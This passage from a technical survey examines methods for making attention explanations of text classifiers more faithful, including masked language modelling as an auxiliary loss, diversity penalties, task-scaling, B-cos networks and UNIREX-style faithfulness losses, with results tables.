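Tutek and Šnajder took the idea from Voita and colleagues, who had trained a six-layer transformer on each of three tasks: predicting the next word, translating, and predicting masked words. The data, architecture and starting parameters were the same, so differences between the models came from the training objective. In all three models, information about the input word fell from layer to layer, but in the masked language model it rose again in the top two layers.

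Voita and colleagues confirmed this pattern with a second test. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences of the word with 9,000 occurrences of its ten closest neighbours in the embedding space, then checked how often similar hidden states belonged to the same word. Occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed up in the upper layers of the translation and next-word models, but the masked language model separated them again.

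The model had not necessarily kept the word all along, even though this looks like the property a heat map needs. Voita and colleagues think the recovered information came from the surrounding words, and call the two phases context encoding and token reconstruction. They also looked separately at positions where they had swapped the original word for a random one. There, information about the visible word decreased from layer to layer, while information about the original word increased. The top layer held the model's guess about which word belonged there.

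In ordinary text, the guess usually matches the visible word, so the mutual information is high. The two may differ when a word is surprising, such as "superb" in an otherwise damning review, and that word can be the one an explanation has to show.

### How guessing hidden words could protect visible ones

A masked word isn't in the encoder's input, so the hidden state at that position must get its information from other positions. Masked language modelling therefore trains the encoder to move information between positions, which makes it an odd way to reduce lateral information leakage.

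The argument for it rests partly on the words that the recipe leaves visible. Out of 1,000 words, the recipe chooses about 150, of which 120 become masks, 15 become random words and 15 stay the same. When a chosen position shows a real word, that word is correct about half the time. Because the input doesn't mark which visible words count towards the loss, the encoder can best reduce the loss by making each visible word readable from its hidden state, while checking it against the context. This incentive comes from a small part of the training signal, and it disappears if the developer masks every chosen word, which is the only kind of replacement that Tutek's thesis describes.

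Shared-weight decoding may also discourage the encoder from spreading the verdict across hidden states. Suppose the hidden state at "the" picks up the review's positive sentiment. If "superb" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, their scores at that position will probably rise, and "the" will lose some probability. But "the" is easy to predict and will often be far ahead anyway, so the loss would rise only slightly at such words, which are where leakage is most misleading. At a masked adjective, the verdict even improves prediction, because the model can use the positive sentiment to rule out "dull".

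Training a classifier on noisy text might make it leak less even without the auxiliary loss. Voita and colleagues found that rare words had an extreme influence on other positions in the next-word model, but not in the lower layers of the masked language model. When they retrained the translation and next-word models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared there too, without any masked-word prediction. Tutek and Šnajder did not include a control classifier trained on noisy text without the auxiliary loss.

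Their encoder's design and the amount of training data also limited how well it could learn the second task. In a single-layer bidirectional LSTM, one half of the hidden state comes from the left-to-right pass and the other from the right-to-left pass. The dot product adds the two halves' scores for each word, so the encoder can combine clues from the left and right only by addition. The SST training set is also small, with 6,898 sentences averaging 17 words, or about 117,000 words in all. A single batch in BERT's pretraining contained 128,000, and pretraining used a million batches.

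### Results with recurrent classifiers

The table shows how many percentage points F1 fell when Tutek and Šnajder replaced the learned attention weights of their single-layer LSTMs. "MLM" marks the classifiers trained with the masked language modelling loss.

| Dataset | Attention | Base, equal weights | MLM, equal weights | Base, shuffled | MLM, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | additive | 2.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 15.6 |
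| SST | dot-product | 2.6 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| AG News | additive | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| AG News | dot-product | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | additive | 9.8 | 76.3 | 14.1 | 66.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | dot-product | 35.2 | 79.6 | 36.8 | 72.8 |
| IMDB | additive | 10.0 | 22.8 | 13.4 | 26.5 |
| IMDB | dot-product | 18.6 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Anemia | additive | 21.6 | 35.0 | 22.4 | 37.7 |
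| Anemia | dot-product | 10.2 | 37.8 | 14.4 | 33.9 |

The masked language modelling loss increased the drop in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On SST, the drop under shuffled weights tripled with additive attention but shrank slightly with dot-product attention. Both drops shrank on IMDB, and the drop under equal weights shrank on AG News with either kind of attention. Tying increased the drop in all 20 comparisons.

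The largest numbers, on 20 Newsgroups, exaggerate the effect. With equal weights, the classifier with additive attention had an F1 of only 15.2, which suggests the same threshold effect that inflates some of the results for tying.

The other two measures improved more consistently. The next table shows the mutual information estimates for the 1,000 most frequent words in the models with additive attention.

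| Dataset | Mutual information, base | Mutual information, MLM | Per-word probability, additive, base | Per-word probability, additive, MLM | Per-word probability, dot-product, base | Per-word probability, dot-product, MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32 | 3.66 | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.693 | 0.664 |
| AG News | 1.94 | 3.85 | 0.887 | 0.695 | 0.862 | 0.698 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 | 3.68 | 0.811 | 0.514 | 0.687 | 0.482 |
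| IMDB | 2.46 | 3.73 | 0.625 | 0.562 | 0.590 | 0.553 |
| Anemia | 3.71 | 4.02 | 0.568 | 0.515 | 0.542 | 0.519 |

Mutual information rose on every dataset, but always less than with tying. This rise is somewhat better evidence than an equal rise with tying would be, because the auxiliary loss doesn't directly reduce the distance between hidden states and embeddings in the intact text. The mean per-word probability fell in all ten comparisons, so the average hidden state contributed less to the prediction.

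On IMDB with dot-product attention, the per-word probability fell but the classifier became less sensitive to its attention weights, possibly because the learned weights were more even to begin with, so replacing them changed less. A developer who looked at only one of the two measures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Comparing all the methods in the 2022 work

Masked language modelling improved sensitivity somewhat less than the other regularizers did in the wider range of recurrent networks that Tutek tested for his thesis. Its effect on mutual information, unlike that of tying, varied a lot between runs. The consistent gains in the 2020 table therefore did not carry over to these networks.

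In their 2022 article, Tutek and Šnajder attribute average changes of −0.14 in F1 and +0.07 in the Brier score to tying. The thesis gives the same two figures as the average effect of regularization in general. Neither figure isolates the effect of masked language modelling, which Tutek found to be weaker, so a developer should expect less from it.

The thesis does compare the individual methods on the share of attention that falls on sentiment words. Tutek used a lexicon of 6,800 positive and negative words and averaged the results over five runs, three network types and three depths. The table converts his totals into percentages of all attention.

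| Method | SST, positive words | SST, negative words | SST, both | IMDB, positive words | IMDB, negative words | IMDB, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 26.4 |
| Concatenation | 14.7 | 19.2 | 33.9 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 38.1 |
| Tying, L1 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 21.0 | 23.5 | 44.5 |
| Tying, L2 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 46.3 |
| Tying, elastic | 18.3 | 20.0 | 38.3 | 21.1 | 23.8 | 45.0 |
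| Masked language modelling | 18.6 | 13.7 | 32.3 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

On IMDB, masked language modelling did about as well as tying. On SST it came last among the regularized models, and nearly all of its gain was on positive words. Tutek doesn't explain this asymmetry.

These percentages measure plausibility, as Tutek acknowledges, which doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Concatenation raised the share on SST from 24.9 to 33.9%, but the predictions of LSTMs and GRUs with concatenation still hardly depended on their attention weights. The lexicon also lacks many words that are specific to films, and the comparison counts those as neutral.

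### Encoders already pretrained on masked words

BERT and RoBERTa were already trained to predict masked words, on far more text. Ordinary fine-tuning then drops the word-prediction loss and trains on labels alone. This may undo what the encoder learned about individual words during pretraining, and keeping the loss might prevent that.

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, give an example from a BERT classifier fine-tuned on IMDB. For each position in a negative review, they looked up the word whose embedding was closest in direction to the hidden state. The hidden state at "ashamed" stayed closest to "ashamed" up to the ninth layer, but by the eleventh the word was no longer among the five closest. In the last layer, dozens of positions had the same closest word, "scenery", which doesn't occur in the review.

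The example suggests that the final hidden states had become alike, as they do when the predicted label leaks into them. But it is only one review, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* showed that a direct lookup can fail to recover a word from BERT's later layers even when a learned linear map succeeds. A standard BERT classifier also takes its prediction from a single special position, so the classification loss doesn't constrain the last layer's outputs at the other positions, which can change without affecting the label.

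In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) kept the word-prediction loss during fine-tuning for a different reason, to make RoBERTa's confidence match its accuracy. They measured the gap by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On the SNLI inference data, adding the loss reduced the gap from 2.21 to 0.67 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 91.9%. On QQP, a collection of question pairs, the gap fell from 2.44 to 0.57 points and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.4%. Their method can also include a penalty on the size of the model's internal vectors, so word prediction may not account for all of the improvement.

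He et al. attribute the improvement to preserving pretrained features. Their plots support this for whole texts. Ordinary fine-tuning made texts from different sources hard to tell apart, and the auxiliary loss reduced this effect. The study did not examine whether each hidden state still represented its own word. Better calibration also doesn't imply a more faithful explanation, because a classifier can report its confidence accurately while its heat map highlights the wrong words.

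*Improving the Reusability of Pre-trained Language Models in Real-world Applications* (Ghanbarzadeh, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) linked the two tasks more closely. Its method masks 5% of the words, has the language model fill the gaps, and trains the classifier to give the completed text its original label. BERT's accuracy rose from 92.4 to 93.1% on SST-2, and from 79.1 to 82.8% on a set of film reviews unlike the training data. This suggests that the classifier relied less on patterns peculiar to its training set, but this study did not test explanations either.

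The method might even make attributions harder to interpret. In one of Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues' examples, the language model changed "mumbles his way through the movie" to "cheer his way through the movie", but the training label stayed "negative". Many such examples could teach a classifier to ignore the word a reader would consider decisive and rely on the rest of the sentence.

Neither study shows that keeping the loss makes a pretrained classifier's explanations more faithful. The masked fine-tuning of Madsen and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it involves no word prediction. The idea that the auxiliary loss improves explanations for BERT and RoBERTa is therefore a conjecture.

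A developer could test the conjecture by fine-tuning two classifiers on the same masked text and adding the word-prediction loss to only one. Otherwise, the classifier with the added loss would be better adapted to masked text, which could distort an erasure test.

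## Making hidden states distinct and adding context-free word scores

Hidden-state tying and masked language modelling are both meant to keep each word recognizable in its own hidden state. Researchers have also tried making the hidden states within a text more distinct from one another, multiplying them by learned word scores that don't depend on context, and rebuilding the whole network so that its output splits into one contribution per word. These methods differ in how much they rely on architecture rather than training.

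### Why similar hidden states make attention interchangeable

An average of nearly identical vectors comes out nearly the same whatever the weights. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that this happens in LSTM classifiers, perhaps because each hidden state summarizes the whole text instead of representing its own word. They measure the similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

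$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

A conicity near 1 means that the hidden states lie in a narrow cone. In the trained LSTMs, conicity averaged between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset. Vectors pointing in random directions would have had a conicity between 0.02 and 0.30.

Conicity depends on the whole vector, while the label depends only on the direction that the final layer uses. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. If a text has the states (1, 5) and (1, −5) and the final layer uses only the first number, both positions give the same logit, so attention can't affect the label even though conicity is just 0.20. If the states are (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the final layer uses only the second number, the positions give opposite labels, so attention decides the label even though conicity is 0.995.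 The per-word logits are therefore a more direct check on whether attention matters.

### Forcing hidden states apart, or rewarding distance

Mohankumar and colleagues tried a constraint and a penalty. In their orthogonalized LSTM, the cell computes its usual output $\hat h_t$ and then subtracts the part that points along the sum of all earlier hidden states:

$$g_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i, \qquad h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top g_t}{g_t^\top g_t}\, g_t$$

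The corrected state also feeds the next step. Every hidden state is therefore at right angles to the sum of its predecessors, whatever the text and whatever the network has learned. The diversity penalty leaves the cell unchanged and adds conicity to the loss, with $\lambda = 0.5$ on most datasets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{conicity}(H)$$

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The fifth column is for a word-by-word network with attention.

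| Dataset | Accuracy, LSTM | Accuracy, orthogonalized | Accuracy, diversity | Accuracy, word-by-word | Conicity, LSTM | Conicity, orthogonalized | Conicity, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 80.05 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.71 | 88.54 | 88.29 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 96.00 | 95.40 | 92.85 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 93.04 | 92.90 | 87.88 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
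| Anemia | 88.54 | 90.17 | 90.09 | 88.27 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 87.05 | 91.99 | 85.39 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 87.02 | 83.20 | 87.04 | 80.60 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

On SST, both modifications eliminate the LSTM's lead over the word-by-word network, which has no context to leak, so a developer might as well use the simpler network there. On Amazon, both modified LSTMs keep a lead of about five points. The penalty was the safer choice for accuracy on these datasets, since the LSTM with the constraint lost 5.3 points on Diabetes and 3.8 on the tweets.

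The penalty reached a lower conicity than the constraint on every dataset, even though the network cannot violate the constraint. The constraint adds each new hidden state at right angles to the running sum, so if all hidden states have the same length, conicity is exactly $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a sentence of $T$ words, or 0.22 for 20 words. The penalty can lower conicity further because training can make hidden states point in opposite directions and cancel out. On a dataset of question pairs, the penalty brought conicity down to 0.04, compared with 0.30 for random directions.

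Hidden states can have low conicity without being distinct, because opposite vectors cancel when averaged. If 51 of a text's 100 hidden states equal some vector $v$ and the other 49 equal $-v$, conicity is 0.02, but the text has only two different hidden states. Neither the constraint nor the penalty requires a hidden state to represent its own word. In a review that contains "superb" twice, both methods tend to push the word's two hidden states apart, while tying pulls them towards the same embedding.

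In Mohankumar and colleagues' tests, shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of both modified LSTMs considerably, while the ordinary LSTM's outputs barely changed on several datasets. Removing hidden states in order of attention also changed the modified models' decisions sooner than the ordinary LSTM's on most tasks. These tests act on hidden states, so a classifier would pass them even if it stored the information about "superb" in the hidden state for "film".

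To test the words more directly, they trained a separate program to find, for each classifier, a short subset of words from which that classifier could still predict the label, and added up the attention on those words. On SST, this share rose from 34.8% with the ordinary LSTM to 62.4% with the diversity penalty, while the subsets shrank from 24.0% to 17.5% of the text. Across eight datasets, the share rose by an average of 54% in relative terms. But on Amazon it rose only from 34.6% to 39.6% while the subsets grew from 16.2% to 24.0% of the text, so the attention per selected word fell. Dividing the average share by the average subset length gives a clear gain on six of the eight datasets, a loss on Amazon and almost no change on Anemia.

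The penalty made the heat maps more plausible. On Yelp, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, and the penalty cut its share of attention to 3.1%. Fifteen computer science graduates compared heat maps for 200 texts from each of four datasets. By majority vote, they preferred those from the classifier trained with the penalty for 72.3% of Yelp reviews and 62.2% of natural language inference examples, and even more often for question pairs and simple question answering.

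### Multiplying hidden states by a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder alone and added a score $\omega_x$ for each word type $x$ that ignores context, as in a bag-of-words model, where "superb" has the same weight wherever it occurs. The classifier multiplies each hidden state by both its attention weight and this score:

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, \omega_{x_t} h_t$$

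They call the method task-scaling, and calculate the score from the $d$ numbers in the word's embedding $e_x$ in three ways:

$$\omega_x^{\text{lin}} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_x\, e_{x,k}, \qquad \omega_x^{\text{feat}} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{x,k}\, e_{x,k}, \qquad \omega_x^{\text{conv}} = \sum_{k} \mathrm{conv}(u_x e_x)_k$$

The linear form learns one number $u_x$ per word, and the feature-wise form learns one for each dimension of each word's embedding. The convolutional form applies 15 learned filters to each word's linearly scaled embedding separately, then sums the results. With SST's vocabulary of 13,686 words and 300-dimensional embeddings, the three forms add 13,686, about 4.1 million and 18,201 parameters, respectively.

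The feature-wise form's extra parameters add little expressive power over the linear form. Chrysostomou and Aletras kept the embeddings frozen, so every form ends up with one fixed score per word type, and both the linear and the feature-wise form can give practically any word any score. Differences between the two must therefore come from how training proceeds.

Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a classifier three times for each combination of five encoders, two attention mechanisms and five datasets. The encoders were an LSTM, a GRU, a convolutional network, a word-by-word network and BERT with an attention layer on top. They ranked words by attention weight, by the gradient of the prediction with respect to the attention weight, and by the product of the two. The table shows the average percentage of decisions that flipped when they deleted the top-ranked word.

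| Ranking | Attention mechanism | No scaling | Linear | Feature-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | additive | 8.4 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Attention weight | dot-product | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Gradient | additive | 8.2 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Gradient | dot-product | 6.9 | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| Weight × gradient | additive | 11.7 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| Weight × gradient | dot-product | 8.2 | 11.8 | 12.6 |

Task-scaling made the gradient rankings better at finding a decisive word and the plain attention ranking worse. (BERT was an exception, since its plain ranking improved with the linear and feature-wise forms.) The output logit suggests why:

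$$W s + b = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, \omega_{x_t} W h_t + b$$

Task-scaling multiplies the hidden state by a word score as well as the attention weight. A heat map of $\alpha_t$ leaves out the score, which may be close to zero at a word with a large attention weight. The gradient of the logit with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $\omega_{x_t} W h_t$, which includes the score, and multiplying this gradient by $\alpha_t$ gives exactly what position $t$ adds to the logit. A developer who adopts task-scaling should therefore display this product instead of the attention weights.

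The plain ranking did improve a little when Chrysostomou and Aletras kept deleting words until the label changed. With dot-product attention, they had to delete 52% of the words with linear scaling and 60% without it. This gain nearly disappears (58% against 60%) in the later figures in Chrysostomou's doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*. The thesis otherwise shows the same mixed pattern, and the share of decisions flipped by one deletion rises from 7.09% to 11.04% for the gradient ranking with dot-product attention.

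Some of the improvement comes from the classifier rather than from its attention. For an LSTM with additive attention on the drug-reaction tweets, linear scaling reduced the share of words that had to be removed to flip a prediction. The share fell from 82% to 54% under leave-one-out and from 80% to 34% under integrated gradients. The weight × gradient ranking needed 32% in the scaled classifier. Since all these rankings improved together, the classifier's predictions had probably become easier to flip. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that their ranking beat other attributions in 40 of 50 cases, but the comparison is uneven because they took the other attributions from classifiers without task-scaling.

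The loss in F1 was mostly within two points. The thesis gives the largest loss as two points, but its table shows the F1 of BERT with dot-product attention falling from 0.91 to 0.85 on SST under the feature-wise form.

Chrysostomou also checked whether the learned numbers $u_x$ could be read like the weights of a bag-of-words model. On IMDB, the words with extreme values included "excellent", "waste" and "perfect". But the signs did not match the labels; on the drug-reaction tweets, for example, "withdrawal" had a negative value although it is evidence for a reaction. He suspects the cause is complex nonlinear relationships between words and labels, but there is a simpler explanation in the formula. The classifier multiplies $u_x$ by the sum of the embedding's numbers and then by the hidden state's contribution $W h_t$. Either can be negative, so the sign of $u_x$ alone doesn't show which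 label a word supports.

The score also multiplies the whole hidden state, including information from neighbouring words. A score of zero for "the" would stop a prediction stored in the hidden state for "the" from reaching the output, but the loss doesn't require the classifier to learn such a score.

### Networks whose own computation gives the attribution

The product $\alpha_t \omega_{x_t} W h_t$ is the exact contribution of a hidden state. B-cos networks also give exact contributions, but trace them through the whole encoder to the word embeddings. The design comes from image recognition, where Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted existing networks instead of training new ones. They describe B-cos explanations as "faithful by design". Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, adapted the method to pretrained language models.

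An ordinary layer multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant, the bias term. A B-cos layer drops the bias, scales the weights to length 1 (written $\hat w$), and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine between weights and input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

Without bias terms, the output of every layer equals a matrix times the layer's input, where the matrix itself depends on the input. Attention layers fit this form because they output weighted sums of transformed inputs. The activation function GELU multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1, and layer normalization without its bias only centres and rescales. Multiplying all these matrices together gives one vector $w_t(X)$ for each position in the text $X$, and the logit $\ell$ of a label splits exactly:

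$$\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(X)^\top e_t$$

The term for position $t$ is the attribution of the word at that position. In an ordinary transformer, the bias terms also leave a remainder that nobody knows how to divide fairly among the words.

The exponent $B$ is meant to reduce noise in the attributions. Because $\hat w$ has length 1, a layer can produce a large output only if its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For two inputs of equal length whose cosines with the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, the first output is 3 times the second at $B = 1$, 5.2 times at $B = 1.5$, and almost 16 times at $B = 2.5$. Training therefore has to align the weights with patterns that matter for the label.

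To convert BERT, Wang and colleagues removed the bias terms and the prediction head's activation function, replaced the linear layers, and fine-tuned the model with a separate yes-or-no loss for each label. They set $B$ to 1.25 on IMDB and 1.5 on AG News and on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. They compared the converted network's attributions with those of six other methods, each applied to an ordinary BERT and to one regularized with Chrysostomou and Aletras's keyword penalty. Besides comprehensiveness, they used a pointing test that needs no masking. The test joins passages with different labels into one text and measures the share of each label's positive attribution that falls within the matching passage. The table gives the best of the six methods for each ordinary or regularized model, with all scores multiplied by 100.

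| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, regularized | Comprehensiveness, B-cos | Pointing, ordinary | Pointing, regularized | Pointing, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.2 | 59.4 | 64.2 | 84.5 | 76.2 | 87.9 |
| IMDB | 58.3 | 65.4 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| HateXplain | 44.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 77.6 |

These columns compare different classifiers, and erasure scores are least reliable for such comparisons. Wang and colleagues' results for a converted RoBERTa compare attribution methods on a single classifier. On AG News, the network's own attribution had a comprehensiveness of 62.5, and Shapley sampling, which averages a word's effect over many random subsets of the text, had 55.3. The scores were 75.2 and 74.3 on IMDB, and 51.3 and 51.5 on HateXplain. In the pointing test, the network's own attribution led on all three datasets, by 3 to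 14 points. It was also much faster, taking 0.08 seconds per text in the BERT experiments on IMDB, compared with 37 seconds for Shapley sampling.

Alignment, which gives the method its name, contributed less to comprehensiveness than the change in classification loss did. On HateXplain, removing alignment by setting $B = 1$ lowered comprehensiveness from 59.7 to 57.2, while returning to the usual classification loss lowered it to 49.2. Removing alignment had a larger effect on the pointing score, which fell from 77.6 to 70.2.

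Five people also rated explanations of 50 texts from AG News and 50 from HateXplain on a scale of 1 to 5. They found the B-cos attributions easier to understand than those of three other methods, and agreed with them more. Both differences were statistically significant. As with the diversity penalty, these ratings measure plausibility.

Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.0% on IMDB. Wang and colleagues report a loss of about one point on the other two datasets, although their ablation lists a gap of 2.1 on HateXplain. The converted model reached its best validation score on IMDB after about 4,300 steps, compared with 6,700 for ordinary fine-tuning. Pretraining it on unlabelled text before fine-tuning raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.9% and the pointing score from 70.7 to 75.0, but took another 31,000 steps.

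Too much alignment harms the B-cos model. At $B = 2.5$, its accuracy on HateXplain fell to 73.6% and its comprehensiveness to 27.1. It also relied more on spurious cues. Among test posts containing the word "black", 49% had the label "toxic". Ordinary BERT predicted "toxic" for 53% of these posts, while the B-cos model predicted it for 57% at $B = 1.5$ and 74% at $B = 2.5$.

### What an architecture can guarantee

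Wang and colleagues argue that constraining explanations through a regularizer does not guarantee better explanations, and they include Tutek and Šnajder's 2022 work in this criticism. Their own results support this argument, since the keyword penalty raised the best comprehensiveness on all three datasets but worsened the best sufficiency on HateXplain from 2.4 to 13.2. The cancelling hidden states show that training can satisfy a penalty in ways its designer did not intend.

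A constraint in the architecture does hold for every text, but it may cover something other than the property a user cares about.

| Method | What the architecture guarantees | What training only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized LSTM | Each hidden state is at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones | Attention weights that affect the label and fall on the words behind it |
| Diversity penalty | Nothing beyond an ordinary LSTM | Hidden states that point in different directions |
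| Task-scaling | Each word type has the same score in every text | Scores near zero for words that carry no evidence |
| B-cos network | The attributions add up exactly to the logit | High attributions for words whose removal changes the prediction |

The B-cos guarantee is the most useful of these, but several different explanations can add up exactly to the same output. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. Its output of 6 equals $3 \cdot x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2$, which gives the first input all the credit, and also $0 \cdot x_1 + 2 \cdot x_2$, which gives it all to the second. Both splits are exact and neither needs a bias term. B-cos networks choose one split by convention. In an attention layer, for instance, they count the attention weights as part of the matrix, so a word that affects the output only by shifting attention to other words receives no credit.

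This may partly explain a weakness that Wang and colleagues report. In the phrase "not good", the attributions for the two words together usually match the phrase's meaning, but the attribution for "good" is positive in some texts and negative in others. They note that other attribution methods have a similar problem with such phrases.

Deleting a word also changes the matrix that multiplies all the remaining words, so the logit may not fall by the amount of the deleted word's attribution. Wang and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked words mattered most, but not whether the size of an attribution matched the change in the logit.

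## Training directly for faithful explanations

Wang and colleagues ran erasure tests on their B-cos classifiers after training. A developer can also include such a test in the training loss, so that the classifier learns to score well on it while learning the labels. Such methods have raised erasure scores considerably, but the higher scores may not mean that the explanations are more faithful, because a classifier can also learn to respond to missing words in whatever way raises its score.

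### From a test score to a loss

*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) trains a task model and a rationale extractor together. The task model is the classifier, an encoder with an output layer. The rationale extractor scores each word, and the top $k$% of words form the rationale $r$. The extractor can be a fixed formula, such as integrated gradients, or a second transformer that learns to score words.

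Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are differences between probabilities, so they convert easily into losses. Chan and colleagues take logarithms and use the correct label, since the predicted label keeps changing during training. If $p(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct label, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m_c,\ \log p(x \setminus r) - \log p(x)\big) + m_c$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m_s,\ \log p(x) - \log p(r)\big) + m_s$$

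The margins $m_c$ and $m_s$ set a floor. Without $m_c$, the classifier could keep lowering its loss by becoming ever more wrong about the text without its rationale. In the earlier example, "a superb, moving film" was positive with a probability of 0.92. Removing "superb" and "moving" lowered this to 0.45, which gives a comprehensiveness loss of 0.28 at a margin of 1. Removing "film" and "a" lowered it only to 0.90, for a loss of 0.98. Training minimises

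$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$$

with the two faithfulness losses averaged over rationales of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. The last term applies when people have marked the important words, and compares the extractor's scores with their marks.

The extractor's scores affect the faithfulness losses only through the choice of the top words. A slight change in a score usually leaves that choice as it was, so the gradient with respect to the scores is zero. The table shows which loss trains which part of the system.

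| Part | Classification loss | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses | Loss on human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output layer | yes | yes | no |
| Classifier's encoder | yes | yes | only if shared |
| Extractor's encoder, if separate | no | no | yes |
| Extractor's output layer | no | no | yes |

The faithfulness losses therefore change how the classifier responds to a given rationale, but they don't directly train the extractor to choose a better one. If the classifier and extractor share an encoder, these losses at least affect the vectors from which the extractor computes its scores. If the scores come from integrated gradients, they change whenever the classifier does, but the loss doesn't control how they change.

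Chan and colleagues trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, three times on each of five datasets. The table compares integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier and on one trained with the two faithfulness losses. CoS-E contains commonsense questions, MultiRC contains reading comprehension questions, and e-SNLI contains natural language inference examples. The task score is accuracy or F1.

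| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, trained | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, trained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.119 | 0.292 | 0.258 | 0.171 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Movies | 0.134 | 0.505 | 0.219 | 0.122 | 95.3 | 93.3 |
| CoS-E | 0.216 | 0.297 | 0.378 | 0.286 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| MultiRC | 0.162 | 0.505 | 0.222 | −0.071 | 69.8 | 66.2 |
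| e-SNLI | 0.308 | 0.330 | 0.414 | 0.383 | 90.8 | 90.3 |

Both measures improved on all five datasets. The baselines included pipelines in which the classifier sees only the words a selector passes on. These pipelines have perfect sufficiency by construction, but their accuracy on SST was only about 79%. The strongest baseline was SGT, which adds a loss similar to sufficiency. The trained classifier beat SGT by 9.2% on a composite of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance.

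The comparison with the ordinary classifier overstates the benefit of training. Integrated gradients is more accurate when it adds up gradients at more steps, but Chan and colleagues used only three because more would have slowed training too much. When they tried more steps on the ordinary classifier on SST, its comprehensiveness rose to 0.265 with 50 steps and 0.278 with 1,000, close to the trained classifier's 0.292. A more accurate calculation could therefore have produced most of the gain, although 50 steps took 12 times as long per text as three. The case for training is stronger with the learned extractor that shares an encoder, which needs only one pass through the network and reached a comprehensiveness of 0.302 and a sufficiency of 0.113.

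### Training the attention distribution

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, do without a separate extractor and train the attention of a transformer to serve as the explanation. Each attention head gives every position a query vector and a key vector, and compares them to decide how much each position attends to the others. IvRA multiplies the queries $Q_h$ and keys $K_h$ of head $h$ by learned weights, one for each feature, and normalizes the results to $\tilde Q_h$ and $\tilde K_h$. It then combines heads and layers using more learned weights, $\lambda_h$ and $\eta_\ell$:

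$$\psi_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} \tilde q_{h,n} \tilde K_h^\top, \qquad \Psi_\ell = \mathrm{norm}\big([\lambda_h \psi_h]_h\big), \qquad r = \sum_\ell \mathrm{norm}\big([\eta_\ell \Psi_\ell]_\ell\big)$$

The result $r$ has one score per word. The normalizing function is either softmax, which gives every word some weight, or sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero.

Xie and colleagues train for four criteria. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the same margin losses as UNIREX, and judging by the formulas, the choice of top words blocks the gradient here too. Simulatability measures how well a second model, the student, can learn to predict the classifier's outputs with the help of its explanations. If $\hat y^S$ and $r^S$ are the student's prediction and attention, the loss is

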